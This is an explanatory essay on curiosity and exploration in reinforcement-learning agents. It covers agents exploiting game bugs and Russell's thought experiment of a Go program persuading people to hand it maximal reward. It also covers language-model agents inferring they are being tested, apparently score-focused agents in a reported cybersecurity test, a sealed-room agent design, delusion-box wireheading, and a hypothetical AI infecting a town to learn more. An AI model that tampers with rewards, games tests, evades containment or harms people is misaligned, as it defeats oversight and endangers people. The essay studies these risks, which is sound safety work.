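Novelty helped Go-Explore find bugs in Montezuma's Revenge, although the method has no curiosity reward. The final room of each level contains gems worth 1,000 points each, and the game normally moves the player to the next level after a short time. A certain sequence of actions lets the player stay in the final room forever while new gems keep appearing. *Go-Explore* reports that 57 of 100 exploration runs completed the first level, and the highest-scoring route in 51 of those 57 used this bug. The researchers removed these routes before training a policy.

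Go-Explore's preference for rarely visited places helped it reach the treasure room, but its preference for higher-scoring routes favoured the bug.

The search method in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* found another bug in the same game, one that nobody had documented. In the room with the torch and the rolling skull, if the player jumps off a rope and hits the skull's platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. A new key eventually appears in the first room, so the player can repeat this indefinitely without finishing the level.

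This method runs many copies of the game and regularly restarts some of them from the most promising copy. It ranks the copies by points and uses novelty, measured by the error in random network distillation, only to break ties. A copy with 500 points from the bug would rank above a copy with 400 points in a room nobody had seen. The search couldn't finish the first level without novelty, but ranking by points kept it at the bug. The researchers wrote a detector that treated any copy using the bug as dead.

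Bugs can also hinder an agent. Ecoffet and colleagues found two in the research version of Montezuma's Revenge. In one of them, the score rolled over when it passed a million, and the emulator treated this as a loss of a million points. This would have given an agent trained with the bug an incentive to stop just short of a million, so they fixed it.

The other bug stopped players from reaching the next level on their last life. The version of Go-Explore that uses a trained policy to return to earlier places had learned to sacrifice lives as a shortcut, because dying didn't lower the score. It often reached the treasure room on its last life and got stuck there. The researchers avoided this by ending each game at the first death.

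An agent with a curiosity reward can also run into the limits of a program, as the Pong agents did when their endless rallies broke the emulator. But they were rewarded for what happened in the game, and nothing suggests that they learned anything about the emulator.

Agents that find bugs could be useful to game developers. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), an account of Google DeepMind's work on games, suggests that a general game-playing agent could keep testing a game as its developers change it.

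### Russell's Go program

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks that a much more capable program could learn about the outside world from a board game. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, points out that AlphaGo treats the Go board as the whole world. Its reward for winning comes from outside that world, so all it can do to get the reward is win. He then imagines a far more intelligent version:

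1. The program doesn't assume that the board is all there is, because this wouldn't explain where its opponent's moves come from.
2. By experimenting, it works out how its computer operates and concludes that other beings must exist.
3. It places stones in patterns to find out whether these beings can understand them.
4. It learns to communicate with them and persuades them to give it the highest reward every time.

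Russell mainly relaxes the condition about representation. Unlike AlphaGo, his program can consider explanations that involve computers or people. He also assumes that it will pursue the reward signal wherever the signal comes from, so it has a use for what it learns.

The program would still need evidence, and this seems to me the weakest part of the argument. Its opponent's moves suggest that something is choosing them and improving as fast as the program does. The rules offer a few more clues. For example, White usually gets several extra points to make up for moving second, and a person might guess from this that someone wanted the game to be fair. But an enormous number of worlds would produce the same rules and moves. Greater intelligence would help the program use evidence better, but it wouldn't help the program distinguish between worlds that look identical from the board. Experiments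 with patterns of stones would help only if someone looked at the patterns and this changed what the program saw next.

The assumption about reward is also debatable. AlphaZero's training algorithm uses game results to adjust the network, but the network never receives the reward as an input. Training a program with rewards makes it better at winning games but doesn't necessarily give it the goal of receiving rewards. Without that goal, the program would have no reason to persuade anyone to change the rewards.

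The argument is more convincing for agents that act in the real world, where they can observe and affect the machinery that produces the reward. In conference slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), Russell warns that such an agent would hijack that machinery. He proposes that the agent treat the reward signal as information about what people want, rather than as the thing to maximise. An agent that tampered with the signal would then lose information it needed.

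### Agents that already know about people

An agent built on a language model meets all three conditions before it plays its first game. The text it learned from contains plenty of evidence about computers, companies and AI research. The model can represent these things, and its training rewarded it for predicting what people wrote about them. If it sees "Activision" at the bottom of the screen, it can connect the name with a company that makes video games.

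The game then only has to provide clues about which part of the outside world the agent is in. If an agent starts with odds of 1 to 10 that it is taking a test, and then sees an instruction that is ten times as likely in a test as elsewhere, the odds become even. AlphaZero couldn't draw this conclusion however many clues it saw, because it has no concept of a test.

This is why the researchers who put language-model agents on a simulated island blocked the agents' access to the simulator's code and the internet, a precaution that would have been pointless with AlphaZero.

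Knowing about the outside world can also help an agent get a higher score. The OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 seemed largely interested in how the test scored them, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI-testing organisation METR. No curiosity reward is known to have played a part. An agent trying to do well in a test has an instrumental reason to find out how the scoring works.

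### Learning in the real world

David Silver, who led the AlphaZero project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, want agents to learn from experience in the real world. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that human data can improve AI only up to a point, and that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. The rewards would be based on measurements of the world. For example, an agent that helps someone get fit could be rewarded according to the person's heart rate and sleep.

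A single measurement can't capture everything people want from an AI system. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, an online critique, quotes Silver and Sutton's sketch of a solution, in which a neural network would calculate the reward from the agent's interactions with its user and its surroundings, and the user could steer how the reward changes. According to the critique, this does not solve the problem of getting the agent to do what people want.

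An agent like this would have the evidence and the incentive that AlphaZero lacks. If a lower resting heart rate earns a higher reward, the agent benefits from learning about both its user's health and the heart-rate monitor. It might discover that readings are lower during sleep and suggest measuring only then. This would raise the reward without making the user fitter, which is a mild version of what Russell warns about.

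An agent can learn only what its simulation contains, which is the argument for training it in the real world. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that an arm can learn basic physics in a simulator, but that simulators leave out the details of contact between surfaces. Even screwing on a bottle cap takes practice in the real world.

Google DeepMind's latest games project, a research partnership with Fenris Creations that it announced in 2026, takes a more gradual approach. Fenris makes EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of people share one universe. Players have fought wars, formed alliances and run an economy there for more than 20 years. Moufarek and Bolton want to use the game to study how agents can keep learning without forgetting old skills, remember things over long periods, plan weeks or months ahead, and deal with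 many other players.

They plan to start with an offline copy of EVE Online, separate from the live players. They would then move to EVE Frontier, a related game whose rules can change, to study how people and agents get along in a shared world. They would consider bringing agents into the live version of EVE Online only once the agents' abilities were mature.

The offline copy protects players from the agents' mistakes. It also removes much of the evidence about people, since an EVE market without players can't show how real traders react to a war. But if the agents are built on a language model, as DeepMind's SIMA 2 is, they will already have learned what people are, and probably a good deal about EVE Online, from the model's training text. Keeping them offline limits what they can do and what else they can learn, but it doesn't remove that knowledge.

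### A boxed agent with no reason to influence the outside

Preventing an advanced agent from learning about the outside world may therefore be impractical. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to remove its reason for influencing that world instead. Their theoretical agent, called BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room:

1. A human operator enters the room, the door locks and an episode begins.
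2. The agent prints text on a screen. The operator types a reply and gives it a reward between 0 and 1.
3. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent gets 0 for every step that was left.
4. Only then can the operator leave and act on what the agent wrote.

The agent acts only to maximise its reward in the current episode. Suppose an episode has ten steps and the agent expects a reward of 0.8 per step, or 8 in total. If it persuades the operator to leave after three steps and take over the world on its behalf, it gets 2.4 for those steps and nothing for the rest. Whatever the operator achieves outside comes too late to raise the reward for that episode.

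Unlike AlphaZero, this agent receives text written by a person, and it can consider any world that a computer could simulate. Cohen and colleagues accept that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that an outside world exists without ever observing it directly. They argue that the agent would keep doing its task even if it knew everything.

The physical design isn't enough, though, because the agent could be wrong about where its rewards come from. It might believe that its reward is whatever number the operator types, or whatever number the computer's memory holds. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit all of its experience. But an agent with the second belief might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the number in the memory.

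Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour world models that use little memory during an episode. The agent multiplies each model's starting probability by β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of units of memory the model needs and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a model that needs 20 extra units becomes about a million times less likely. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens and working out any changes afterwards. In such a model, the agent's actions cannot affect its current rewards through the outside world.

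As β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models for good provably approaches 1. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model linking the agent's rewards to its influence on the outside world needs more memory than the true model. As loose support for this assumption, more successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments.

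Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to consider an impossibly large number of worlds. There is also no definite guarantee for the period before the agent settles on a harmless model. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world, but they don't prove this.

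The agent can still affect the outside world, since the operator is supposed to leave with its answers. It is rewarded for answers that convince the operator, some of which may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument against its own answer.

The design also depends on the agent ignoring rewards from later episodes. A curiosity reward that carries over between episodes, as in random network distillation, would give the agent a reason to care what the operator does after leaving, because this could affect what the agent sees in later episodes.

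## How dangerous is exploration itself?

Montezuma's Revenge restarts when an agent loses its last life, but a robot that drives down a staircase may never move again. Theorists call a world ergodic if an agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can recover from every mistake. A game that restarts is ergodic in this sense, but the real world isn't, because it contains traps, which are states that permanently reduce how well an agent can do.

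*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes the problem of safe exploration. A learning agent sometimes has to take actions whose consequences it doesn't understand well, and some of these may do harm. At worst, an agent in an Atari game loses some points or takes some damage. The paper adds that sophisticated exploration could do more harm than random moves, because the agent may consistently follow a bad plan. A robot moving at random near a staircase will mostly shuffle about, but one looking for unseen rooms may head straight down the stairs.

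### Does curiosity make an agent careful or reckless?

A curiosity reward doesn't measure danger, so it can push an agent toward danger or away from it. In the large-scale study by Burda and colleagues, curious agents avoided dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict well.

Random network distillation (RND) rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar screens. Burda and colleagues noticed that once RND agents had collected all the points they could get reliably, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Agents did similar things in Pitfall. The researchers suggest this may be because dangerous situations are hard to reach, so they stay rare in the agent's experience and keep producing a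 reward.

Restarts also reduce how much an agent loses when a risk fails, which is why RND's curiosity reward continues after "game over". Burda and colleagues give the example of a player, Alice, who tries a tricky manoeuvre to reach a secret room. Suppose the room is worth 10 points of curiosity reward, the manoeuvre works 30% of the time, and having to replay the start of the game after a failure is equivalent to losing 2 points. An attempt is then worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 points, so she should try it. If death were permanent and she lost 50 points of future discoveries, the same attempt would be worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 50 = −32 points. An agent trained with restarts learns to take such risks, even if it will later be used where failure is permanent.

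Designers can make a curiosity reward more cautious. Zhou, Machado and Harteveld (2023), in *Cautious Curiosity*, changed the reward from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module so that it rises with the prediction error up to a threshold, ψ, and then falls. If the scaling factor is 1, the reward above the threshold is

curiosity reward = 2ψ − prediction error

With ψ = 5, an error of 4 adds 4 points to the agent's reward, an error of 8 adds 2, and an error of 12 subtracts 2. Zhou and colleagues wanted a Super Mario Bros. agent that plays like a person, and they drew on research suggesting that people lose interest in things that are too unfamiliar.

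This would be a weak safety measure. The threshold keeps growing as the agent sees more of the game, so the agent becomes less cautious over time. Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign of danger. Some unfamiliar things are harmless, and the skull can still kill an agent that has jumped over it a thousand times.

### How small risks add up

If an agent tries 5,000 untested actions, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently disabling it, its chance of surviving them all is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%. In a game with restarts, the same agent would lose about five times and continue exploring after each loss.

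If the risk were 1 in 10,000, the agent would have a 61% chance of surviving 5,000 actions, but its chance of surviving 50,000 would again be under 1%. Any constant risk eventually ruins an agent that keeps taking it. The agent has a chance of surviving forever only if the risk per action shrinks fast enough that its sum over all actions is finite. For example, if the risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves after every 1,000 actions, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2, and the chance of surviving forever is about e^−2, or 13.5%.

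An agent can't rely on its own survival as evidence that a world is safe. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that when an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, surviving a risk of death makes it more confident that its environment is safe. Suppose an agent starts with even odds between a safe world and one where each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing it. After surviving 5,000 actions, it puts the odds at about 149 to 1 in favour of the safe world. If 1,000 of these agents started in the dangerous world, about seven would survive, each almost certain that it was in the safe one.

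### Why guaranteed success leads into traps

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that asymptotically optimal agents, which are certain to end up acting as well as possible, can't avoid this kind of repeated risk.

Let V be the agent's expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale where 1 means the highest possible reward at every step forever. Let V* be the most that any policy could get from the same point. An agent is asymptotically optimal if

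V* − V → 0

as time goes on, with probability 1, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. (A weaker version only requires the average gap to shrink to zero.)

This is a weaker requirement than it might seem, because V* depends on where the agent is now. An agent that has fallen into a pit where every action earns no reward is acting optimally, since no other policy would do better from there.

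The theorem also needs an assumption about the real environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven". It means that no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. The proof then shows that the agent has to keep trying everything:

1. Suppose the agent has pulled a lever ten times and nothing has happened.
2. There is a possible world that has looked exactly the same so far, but in which the eleventh pull gives the highest reward forever.
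3. If the agent never pulled the lever again, it would fall short of the best policy in that world forever. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable world therefore has to pull it again.
4. The same argument applies after the eleventh pull, the twelfth and so on, so the agent has to pull the lever infinitely many times.

The argument also works for any longer sequence of moves that a program could specify, as long as the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to start it. If one of these sequences destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time the agent tries it, the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. So the agent is eventually destroyed, unless its opportunities to destroy itself run out.

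Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer harm itself, because an agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before that happened. They don't apply the word to a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself.

Step 3 depends on the "No Heaven" assumption, because an agent that already gets almost the highest possible reward has nothing to gain from the lever. But even without this assumption, the result holds for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time. Two of them, BayesExp and Inq, explore by seeking information gain, so replacing surprise with information gain doesn't remove the danger.

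One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never rule it out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out, even if it also thought flying unlikely.

The theorem shows that an agent guaranteed to find the best policy in every possible world can't also be kept safe in a world with accessible traps. Agent57 has no such guarantee, so the theorem doesn't imply that it would destroy itself outside a game.

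### Can an agent decide to stop exploring?

An agent doesn't have to be asymptotically optimal. A Bayes-optimal agent chooses whatever has the highest expected reward given its current beliefs, so it explores only when it expects exploring to bring more reward. The best-known example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world.

Cohen and colleagues give an example of how such an agent stops exploring. The agent has two buttons. The safe button always gives a reward of 0.5. The mystery button either never gives a reward, or gives nothing until some unknown time and always gives a reward of 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to the mystery button never giving a reward and 25% to it giving rewards from the start, and spreads the other 25% over later starting times.

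With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing only the safe button has a value of 0.5. If the agent tries the mystery button once and goes back to the safe one when it fails, the value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so the agent should try it at least once. Now suppose the agent tries the mystery button at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the button never pays rises to 102/103. Another attempt is worth at most

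(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. It could be wrong and miss a much higher reward forever, but Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to stop when further exploration isn't worth the risk.

One objection to their pessimism about exploration is that designers could build Bayes-optimal agents. Cohen has replied that such an agent handles the trade-off between learning and safety better than one that tries everything, but that nobody can say in general how much it will explore. This depends on its starting beliefs, and almost any behaviour is Bayes-optimal for some set of starting beliefs. For example, a robot that starts out convinced that stairs are harmless will drive down them and still be Bayes-optimal.

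Another objection is that the theorem covers absurd worlds, such as one where the laws of physics change tomorrow, and that people can ignore these worlds and still learn a lot. Cohen answers that an agent facing more realistic kinds of uncertainty must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. I think the objection defeats the theorem's most extreme conclusion, since an agent that rules out magic levers can stop pulling them. But ruling them out requires prior knowledge, as does every practical method for exploring safely.

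### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose that somebody else should do the exploring. Their theoretical agent, Mentee, has a mentor, who could be a person or a program that people already trust. At each step, Mentee does the following:

1. It estimates how much it would learn about the world and about the mentor's behaviour if the mentor took over for a while.
2. It uses this estimate to set the probability of handing over control. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action.
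3. If it keeps control, it chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

Mentee therefore uses information gain to decide when to ask for help, not to choose its own experiments. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking eventually falls to zero and that Mentee ends up doing at least as well as its mentor. The probability falls because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Once Mentee can predict how much reward following the mentor would earn, it will detect if its own plan is worse.

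The experiment placed Mentee on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. Some squares contained dispensers that gave 1 point with probability 0.75. Each square also had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on about 6.7% of its steps. Beating the other three agents isn't very surprising, because none of them had a mentor who knew where the traps were. Beating its own mentor is more impressive, because it shows that a mentor can be useful without being good at the task.

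The proof shows only that Mentee's exploration is safe, though, and only if the mentor avoids traps. Mentee can still fall into a trap when it acts alone, because it may wrongly generalise from what it has seen and choose a fatal action that it expects to bring a high reward.

Cohen and colleagues think it would be better for the mentor to veto dangerous actions, if it can recognise them, because this would interfere less with the agent. But a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without knowing it is dangerous. That person would be a safe mentor but might not know when to veto.

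Human oversight also depends on supervisors doing their job. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) discusses two accidents involving self-driving vehicles. In determining their probable cause, the US National Transportation Safety Board focused on inadequate safety measures. The paper attributes both accidents more to people's lack of engagement with a safety feature than to the way the feature worked.

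### Exploring within safety limits

People often explore where they are unsure what will happen but confident that it won't be disastrous. Someone trying a new restaurant doesn't know whether they will like the food, but is fairly sure it won't seriously harm them. An agent can do something similar if it knows which outcomes to avoid and can estimate how likely they are.

Researchers usually score unsafe behavior separately from the agent's reward, for example by adding 1 for each collision, and set a limit on the total. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) explains that safe exploration requires every policy the agent uses during training to be safe, not just the final one.

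As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, combine such a limit with a curiosity reward. Their agent repeats four steps:

1. It uses its experience to work out a range of plausible models of the world.
2. It rules out any policy that would exceed the cost limit in even one of these models.
3. From the remaining policies, it picks the one that leads to the situations its models are least certain about. This uncertainty is its curiosity reward.
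4. It follows that policy and updates its models, which may let it rule in more policies.

Suppose a robot is allowed an average of at most one collision per run. Its models predict between 0 and 0.1 collisions on route A, between 0.2 and 0.8 on route B, and between 0 and 3 on route C. An agent that chose routes only by uncertainty would take route C, but ActSafe takes route B because route C could exceed the limit. What it learns there about its steering might narrow the prediction for route C to between 0 and 0.7, which would make that route available too. After a fixed number of runs, ActSafe switches from curiosity to the task reward and keeps the same collision limit.

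Yarden As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an idealised version of ActSafe stays within the limit in every episode. The proof requires at least one policy known to be safe at the start. It also assumes that the agent's estimates of its own uncertainty are reliable and that small changes in an action have limited effects. This last assumption fits a cliff edge poorly, because moving one centimetre further can cause a fall.

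In simple pendulum and cart-pole tasks, ActSafe incurred no safety costs while it learned. A version that used only its average model did incur them, as did another curious agent that had no safety limits. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower task reward than either of them.

The safety results were weaker when the agent had to learn from camera images. As and colleagues first let it collect data for 200,000 steps without penalising unsafe behaviour, because a newly created neural network cannot yet predict what is dangerous. After that, ActSafe broke the limits much less than the other methods, but still broke them sometimes. It also did much better than an agent without a curiosity reward in three navigation tasks with sparse rewards, and it exceeded the limit only once. Curiosity can therefore help an agent explore safely, but this version needs a supervised place to collect its first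 data.

An agent can also explore safely without a curiosity reward. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a limited number of possible worlds from the agent's beliefs and require its policy to be safe in all of them. They replace the usual exploration bonus with a constraint on the agent's uncertainty. They report safe and efficient exploration in simulations and on a real robot, and prove that the agent stays safe with high probability under certain conditions. The number of samples matters, because if a danger exists in only 1% of the plausible worlds, a random sample of 20 worlds will miss it about 82% of the time.

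Some methods require much more detailed knowledge. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a framework called ATACOM, which converts each action the agent chooses into a safe one. This requires knowledge of how the system responds to actions and an exact formula for each constraint. An engineer could write such a formula to keep a robot arm above a table, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that designers could anticipate every possible failure in more complicated settings.

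### Practising in simulation

An agent can make its most dangerous mistakes in a simulator and then continue learning in the real world. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy that they have trained in a simulator or on recorded data. It is safe but not very good at the task. Their method, SOOPER, lets the agent try something new only if

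cost so far + worst-case cost of trying this action and then switching to the cautious policy < limit

Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. If the limit is 10 and the agent has already used up 6, it may try an action with a worst-case cost of 3 but not one with a worst-case cost of 5. (The full formula also gives later costs less weight.)

Between real runs, the agent practises inside a learned world model, as Plan2Explore does, where it can try unsafe behaviour without harming anything. Each practice run ends when the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent gets the reward the cautious policy would be expected to earn from there. This encourages the agent to look for safe ways to do better. The agent also gets a curiosity reward for going where the model is uncertain.

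Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the world behaved differently from the one used to train the cautious policy. It stayed within the safety limit throughout learning in all five, and it did at least as well as any other method that also stayed within the limit. They then used it, with a cautious policy trained in a physics simulator, on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. After training on the real car, SOOPER averaged roughly twice the cautious policy's reward over five repetitions, and it stayed within the limit while it learned.

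SOOPER's safety guarantee holds only if the cautious policy is safe outside the simulator. The designers therefore need to know how much the simulator could differ from reality. If they left the stairs out of the simulator, the robot could finish its practice without learning to avoid them.

ActSafe and SOOPER also learn in episodes and return to a starting state after each one. Resetting is possible with a toy car on a test track, but not with an agent that has to keep working in the same world after each mistake. Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single run, without resets, as an unsolved problem.

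## Would an AI that wanted only knowledge be safe for people?

Most agents in research on safe exploration have a task as well as a curiosity reward. Theorists have also studied knowledge-seeking agents, whose only goal is to learn how their environment works. One advantage of these agents is that they have no reason to fool themselves with fake observations. Elon Musk has suggested that a very curious AI would be safe for people because it would find them interesting. Critics reply that being interesting wouldn't protect people, and that a very capable AI may not value discovery for its own sake.

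### An agent that crosses out possible worlds

AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every computable world, needs a teacher to choose its rewards. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed an agent that needs no teacher, because its only goal is to explore its whole world as well as possible.

The agent starts with a list of all the programs that could be producing its observations. Each program has a weight, and each extra bit of length halves it, so simple explanations count for more. After each observation, the agent removes the programs that would have produced something different. It chooses the actions it expects to leave the least weight on the list a fixed number of steps from now.

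Suppose there are four possible worlds, each with a weight of 1/4, and the agent can open one of three doors:

- Door A leads to a red room in one world and a blue room in the other three. The expected remaining weight is 1/4 × 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 0.625.
- Door B leads to a red room in two worlds and a blue room in the other two. The expected remaining weight is 0.5.
- Door C leads to a room of a different colour in each world. The expected remaining weight is 0.25.

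The agent opens door C, where it is least able to predict what it will see. If nothing in the world is random, this is a good way to learn, because the agent can be unsure what it will see only if it is unsure which world it is in.

Randomness breaks this connection because the agent's list contains only programs for worlds without randomness. Each new pattern of television static rules out some of those programs, so it looks like a discovery. Orseau admitted in an interview with Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that his 2011 agent might stare at a detuned TV forever. Game-playing agents rewarded for surprise have the same noisy-TV problem.

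### Rewarding only information

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this with an agent that maximises its expected information gain. It considers all computable worlds, including random ones. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give its objective for a fixed number of steps. In slightly simplified notation, it is

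value of a plan = sum over worlds ν of w(ν) × [sum over observations e of ν(e) × log₂(ν(e) / ξ(e))]

Here w(ν) is the probability the agent currently assigns to world ν, and e is a possible sequence of observations. ν(e) is the probability of e if ν is the real world and the agent follows the plan. ξ(e) is the agent's overall probability for e, which is the average of ν(e) over all the worlds, weighted by w(ν).

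Suppose the agent has narrowed the possibilities down to two equally likely worlds. Pulling a lever turns on a red light 90% of the time in one world and 10% of the time in the other. Otherwise the light is blue. A television shows one of 100 random pictures and works the same way in both worlds.

For the television, ν(e) and ξ(e) are both 1/100, so the logarithm of their ratio is 0 and watching has no value. For the lever, ξ(e) is 1/2 for either colour, and the value is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. The 2013 agent therefore pulls the lever, whereas an agent that maximised surprise would watch television.

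Orseau and colleagues prove that the 2013 agent doesn't mistake noise for information, and show that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. An agent that pursues rewards generally doesn't learn this. As Leike and Hutter explain, a Bayesian agent like AIXI eventually learns how well its own policy does, but it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. For example, the agent with the mystery button gave up on it after one failure because a safe button gave enough reward. A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't pursue rewards, so a safe button gives it no reason to stop exploring.

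The agent also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, because it would have nothing left to learn if it saw the same thing forever whatever it did. But it can avoid only the traps it expects, and it will risk one if the chance of being trapped is small enough. Suppose it expects to learn 50 more bits if it stays out of a new room. Entering would teach it 3 extra bits but might trap it, and then it would learn nothing more. If the chance of being trapped is 10%, it expects to learn 3 + 0.9 × 50 = 48 bits by entering, so it stays out. If the chance is 1%, it expects to learn 3 + 0.99 × 50 = 52.5 bits, so it goes in. An agent that keeps taking such risks can still end up in a trap.

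Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested simplified knowledge-seeking agents in a maze of 10 by 10 squares. One square had a dispenser that gave a reward at random, 75% of the time. In the easier version, the agents knew the map and only had to find the dispenser. Once they found it, its rewards were the only thing they couldn't predict, and two versions of the 2011 agent stayed there. The 2013 agent had nothing left to learn, so it wandered at random and explored slightly more of the maze.

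In the harder version, the agents also had to learn the layout, and the 2013 agent explored considerably more than the other two. In one example, it found the dispenser early and ignored it, and by step 440 it had discovered over 90% of the maze.

These were small worlds, and the agents planned only six steps ahead. Aslanides and colleagues stress that the theoretical agents are models of rational behaviour, not practical algorithms. Leike and Hutter prove that a program could find a nearly optimal policy for a knowledge-seeking agent, but only by repeatedly revising its answer, and it could never determine whether its current answer was final.

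### The delusion box

An agent in the real world may be able to tamper with its own sensors. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) represents this with an imaginary device called a delusion box. Everything the agent observes passes through the box. At first, the box passes on each observation unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to show anything.

A reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose the agent gives probability P to the box being real, and expects an average reward of r from working honestly. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, if we generously assume a perfect reward in worlds where there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

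P > 1 / (2 − r)

Raising the reward for honest work delays the cheating but doesn't prevent it, because the agent will still use the box once it is sure enough that the box is real. That threshold is about 67% if honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, and 91% if it brings 0.9.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would use the box. One has a goal, such as a finished bridge, that it checks through its observations. It can set the box to show a finished bridge, which is quicker than building one. The other gets a reward each time it correctly predicts what it will observe. It can set the box to show a blank screen forever and predict every observation correctly.

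The knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from fake observations, because it wrote the program that produces them. Suppose the agent is considering 1,000 possible worlds, all containing a delusion box. A blank screen from the box looks the same in every world, so it rules none of them out. Real observations could narrow the list to one. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent can easily fake rewards but not knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into the fake. He thought knowledge might be the only interesting goal that is hard to fake in this way.

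Ring and Orseau present these conclusions as arguments, not rigorous proofs. They claim only that a knowledge-seeking agent that already knows its environment and acts optimally won't use the box consistently. If the 2011 agent could feed static into the box, it might keep doing so, and Orseau agreed that this could count as self-delusion. The 2013 agent should ignore the static.

The argument also assumes that the agent knows what its own program will do. An ideal agent with unlimited computing power would, but a real one might not. It could have the box display the results of a calculation too long to do internally, and the agent would then learn some mathematics but nothing about the world outside.

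Real curious agents are even less protected, because their curiosity reward is a number that a program calculates. If an agent came to pursue that number, it would gain more by overwriting the number than by exploring. Although its reward is for novelty, it would have the same incentive to use a delusion box as any other reward-seeking agent.

Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes a different solution from making an agent want only knowledge. It defines the agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that wants a real bridge would then see that reprogramming the delusion box doesn't build one. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an agent with a bad model has more basic problems. For example, it may shoot itself because it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

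### What the objective leaves out

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general AI, because it alone does what its designers intended, which is to gather knowledge. But the formula for the 2013 agent, which contains possible worlds, observations and probabilities, has no term for whether people are alive, free or in pain.

Suppose such an AI wants to learn how a new virus spreads. Watching people who already have it would give the AI 10 bits of information, while infecting a town would give it 12. Human researchers would give up the extra 2 bits to avoid harming people, but the AI would infect the town. If the infected people would stop cooperating and the AI would lose 3 bits later as a result, infecting the town would yield only 9 bits overall, and the AI would choose to watch. It avoids harming people only when harming them would leave it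 with less information overall.

The result about traps doesn't help here, because it concerns traps for the agent. If every person on Earth died but the agent could keep learning, the agent wouldn't be in a trap.

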